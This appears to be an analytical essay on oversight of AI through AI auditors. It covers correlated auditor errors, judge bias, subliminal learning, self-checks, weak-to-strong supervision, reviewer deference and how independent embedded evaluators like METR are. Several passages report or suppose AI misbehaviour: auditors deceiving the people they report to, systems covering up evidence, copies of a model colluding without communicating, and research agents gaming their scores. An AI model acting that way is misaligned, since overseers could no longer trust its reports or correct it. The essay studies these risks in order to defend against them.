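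If the trend has continued, using an auditor from a different company gives less protection than it used to. But the trend has other possible explanations. When a benchmark's official answer is wrong, good models tend to "fail" that question in the same way, and such questions make up a larger share of a good model's mistakes. Models from different companies may also have learned from text written by the same third model. The study used exam questions and models from before 2025, so it doesn't show how much today's auditors' mistakes overlap when they read agents' transcripts.

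Combining auditors can also raise the number of false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs, one auditor caught 1,600 of the 2,000 bad runs and wrongly flagged 4,900 harmless ones. Suppose the company adds an equally good auditor, and the correlation between the two auditors is 0.5 for both misses and false alarms. If the company reviews every run that either auditor flags, it catches 1,760 bad runs but gets about 7,200 false alarms. If it reviews only the runs that both flag, it catches 1,440 bad runs and gets about 2,600 false alarms.

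### Judges that favour similar models

Earlier research found that judge models give their own answers higher marks than they deserve. Some leaderboards therefore leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether that is enough.

In one study, 39 models answered 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. The models' multiple-choice answers to the same questions gave their true accuracy and their similarity to each judge. One judge, a Qwen model with 72 billion weights, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

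Across all the judges, the correlation between a model's scores and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Part of this is because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was 0.60 to 0.65 for judges with fewer than 32 billion weights and 0.35 to 0.45 for larger ones. Larger judges seem less affected, though none was free of the problem.

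Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates with skills like their own. However, a judge with no preference for similar models could produce the same pattern. If the judge has learned the wrong country for a river, it will mark that answer as correct whenever another model gives it, and models with similar mistakes will benefit most. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because an answer key would correct the judge's factual errors but not a preference for a familiar style.

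A judge can also favour a model that it helped to train. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examined judges alongside "student" models trained on data those judges had generated. It found that each judge was clearly biased towards its own student. The bias was larger for smaller students and hardest to detect on subjective questions. Many audit questions are subjective, such as whether an agent's explanation was misleading or merely incomplete.

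An auditor can be related to the model it audits even when different companies make them. For example, a Qwen model wrote maths problems for Nemotron's training data, so a Qwen judge would be a questionable choice for grading Nemotron's mathematics.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Models can pass on traits through text that doesn't mention them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025:

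1. Researchers tell a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats.
2. The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing the sequence "845, 778, 982".
3. The researchers fine-tune a student model on these numbers.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes answers with enthusiasm about cats.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also in a Qwen model. They didn't find it when the teacher and student started from different base models, probably because the numbers carry faint traces of the teacher's weights that affect a student only if its weights are similar.

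The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is correct, traits may pass less easily under other training methods. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to tell whether this explanation applies to the GPT results.

Neither a person nor an AI auditor could find any sign of cats in the numbers, so inspecting a dataset can't rule out this kind of inheritance. Someone who knows the model's lineage at least knows to test for the teacher's traits. Lineage also matters when choosing an auditor. If the auditor and the audited model share a base model and learned from the same teacher, both may have the teacher's flaw, and the auditor may not recognise it as one. This is an inference from the experiments, which didn't test auditors. Reading a related model's transcript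 wouldn't give an auditor the trait, because reading doesn't change the auditor's weights.

A careful company would pick an auditor that has no known ancestor or teacher in common with the audited model. Because published lineages are incomplete, it should also measure how much the two models' errors overlap on labelled cases, which requires only the models' answers to those cases.

### An auditor that misreports

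Some systems use a model to audit itself. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) describes how Claude checks its own conversations for misuse immediately after replying. Anthropic has used this check internally since June and says it has caught misuse that specialised classifiers missed. Claude has access to the whole conversation and interprets it better than a small classifier would.

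O'Shei objects to relying on self-checks because a prompt clever enough to get a harmful answer out of a model may also convince the model that the answer was harmless. A separate classifier understands less but isn't subject to the same persuasion. The two checks probably fail for different reasons, so using both makes sense. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-checks with fixed rules that the model can't override.

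In that case a user deceives the auditor, but an auditor could also deceive the people it reports to. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that the tools that record their activity be protected as security-critical infrastructure.

No one knows whether an AI auditor has ever cleared a model it knew had misbehaved. OpenAI's investigators noticed no specific lies in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, but a successful deception would look just like a clean audit.

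Catching all 60 planted violations suggests that an auditor misses fewer than 5% of real ones, but only if it detects both kinds equally well.

Auditors might be able to collude without communicating. Two copies of a model that see the same evidence could each decide to leave out the same thing because they have the same weights. Goel and colleagues mention that similarity could help agents cooperate, including in schemes against their overseers, but they didn't test this. Choosing auditors from different model families should reduce the risk, although models with similar training could still have similar aims.

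The most useful safeguards don't depend on the auditor's motives. People can decide which records the auditor must examine, keep the originals where it can't alter them, and read a random sample of the runs it cleared.

### Who audits the auditor?

If another AI checks the auditor, something has to check that AI too, and so on without end. If this regress argument is right, no chain of AI auditors is enough to justify trust.

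Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose every available model misses the same 10% of violations, and each misses a further 10% at random. Two auditors together would miss 11.1% and three would miss 10.1%, but a hundred would still miss 10%.

The regress can stop at a check that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, such as comparing file hashes or timestamps in a separate log. These checks can also fail, for example because of a bug or a false log entry, but they don't share a language model's weaknesses. The same regress arises in financial audits, which people rely on because outsiders can compare the accounts with bank statements and count the stock.

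Many defenders of AI auditing also reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. This is usually true of findings with evidence anchors. The argument is weaker when the checker is another model, because a stylistic preference it shares with the model being checked could still influence its verdict. Goel and colleagues suggest that checking may have a larger advantage over finding when the two models differ more.

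The reply also works only if people can understand what they are checking. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) warns that AI systems may eventually produce research that people can't easily verify, which it calls "alien science". An anchor wouldn't stop the regress if it pointed to a passage that no human could follow.

### Can a weaker model supervise a stronger one?

Another way to stop the regress is to audit with an older model that people know well and consider too limited to deceive them. But such a model may also be too limited to understand what a stronger model is doing.

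Researchers study a related problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns a task from a weaker model's answers. They measure success with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

```
PGR = (strong model after training − weak teacher)
    / (best the strong model could do − weak teacher)
```

A PGR of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. On average, the weak teachers were right 79.2% of the time. The strong models were right 82.5% of the time after learning from the teachers and 86.3% after learning from correct answers. These averages give a PGR of 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

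A student model can outperform its teacher partly because it doesn't copy every mistake. On questions that the teacher got wrong but the student could get right with ideal training, the student was right 71.9% of the time. The student also learned from the teacher. It was right on 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but the student would miss even with ideal training. The gains were larger when the two models were less similar. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy, so a teacher from a different model family seems preferable here too.

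In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong supervision. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, and the student was one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then had five days to propose ideas, run experiments and share their results on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

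The best method also worked on new kinds of tasks, though less consistently. Its PGR was 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. The company cautions that it tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, and that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they had.

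The agents doing this safety research also cheated to raise their own scores. In one task, the student was supposed to learn mathematics from the teacher's answers. An agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In a programming task, where the student had to predict whether code was correct, an agent ran the code and read off the result. People at Anthropic had to catch and disqualify these cases to keep them out of the reported results.

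The experiment also produced some evidence that copies of the same model think alike. Each copy of Claude normally began with a different vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human score. A company that runs many copies of one auditor might get more varied investigations by giving each a different starting point, but this wouldn't help with a blind spot that all the copies share.

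Even a PGR of 1 on all these tasks wouldn't show that a weak auditor can catch a strong agent's misbehaviour. The student was trying to learn, whereas an agent under audit might be trying to hide something. Researchers could also calculate the score because they had the correct answers, which an auditor in real use wouldn't have. Weak-to-strong training may help to build better auditors, but it hasn't shown that people can trust an old model to supervise a new one.

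### Human reviewers who defer to the auditor

A human reviewer is less likely than another language model to share an AI auditor's blind spots, but this helps only if the reviewer judges each finding independently. Suppose an auditor submits 100 findings, 30 of them false, and a reviewer approves all the true ones but rejects only 40% of the false ones. Of the 88 approved findings, 18 (about 20%) are still false. Reporting that a human reviewed every finding would be accurate, but readers would not learn from it how many approved findings are false.

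Even the expert investigators at OpenAI took some time to notice that a figure was missing data. Samuel Bowman caught saboteurs by reading transcripts instead of relying on the auditing agent's summary. Neither case measures how often reviewers defer to an AI auditor.

A company could measure how well its reviewers catch the auditor's mistakes by adding some false findings to the ones they check and counting how many they approve. It could also ask reviewers for their own verdict before showing them the auditor's. Goel and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because people will defer more to AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to find.

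### Are evaluators inside a company independent?

Human auditors can also be too close to the company they are checking. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic adds that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, talk to staff and find blind spots.

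EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic says it can't veto them. However, Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no, on four grounds:

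- **Personal ties.** METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with similar ties would have to withdraw.
- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which are the companies' main product. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits to having no proof.
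- **Power.** A bank can't expel its regulator, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. This answers part of the objection about money, but disclosure doesn't remove the personal ties, and no METR policy could give it a regulator's powers.

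METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published seven weeks after Gyges's essay, provides evidence for both sides. It examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and access to private documents clearly made it more informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that Anthropic had told the public in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version of the same report put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", a point that a captured evaluator would have had little reason to make.

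Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists further limits. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

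Formal standards may not catch such pressures. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators.

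Gyges is right that METR doesn't resemble a bank regulator, because it can't compel Anthropic to show it anything or to act on a finding. But METR can still tell the public things the company didn't, as it did with its figure of 1.97. Calling it "not a meaningful check" is about right if a check needs the power to stop something, but too strong if informing the public counts.

According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people carried out the assessment over eleven weeks, and METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse data. AI lets a small team examine a large company, but here that company supplied the AI, presumably its own models. An evaluator in that position depends on the company for both access and tools, and the tools may have the same blind spots as the company. The evaluator could rely less on the company's tools by repeating important analyses with another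 developer's model, if the company allowed its private data to leave its systems.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties to Anthropic. It also chose the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients and may not depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious interest in keeping the relationship friendly.

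Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. It has committed to proposing, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence. With public funding, the company would no longer pay its evaluator, but it could still end the evaluator's access unless the evaluator had a legal right to it.
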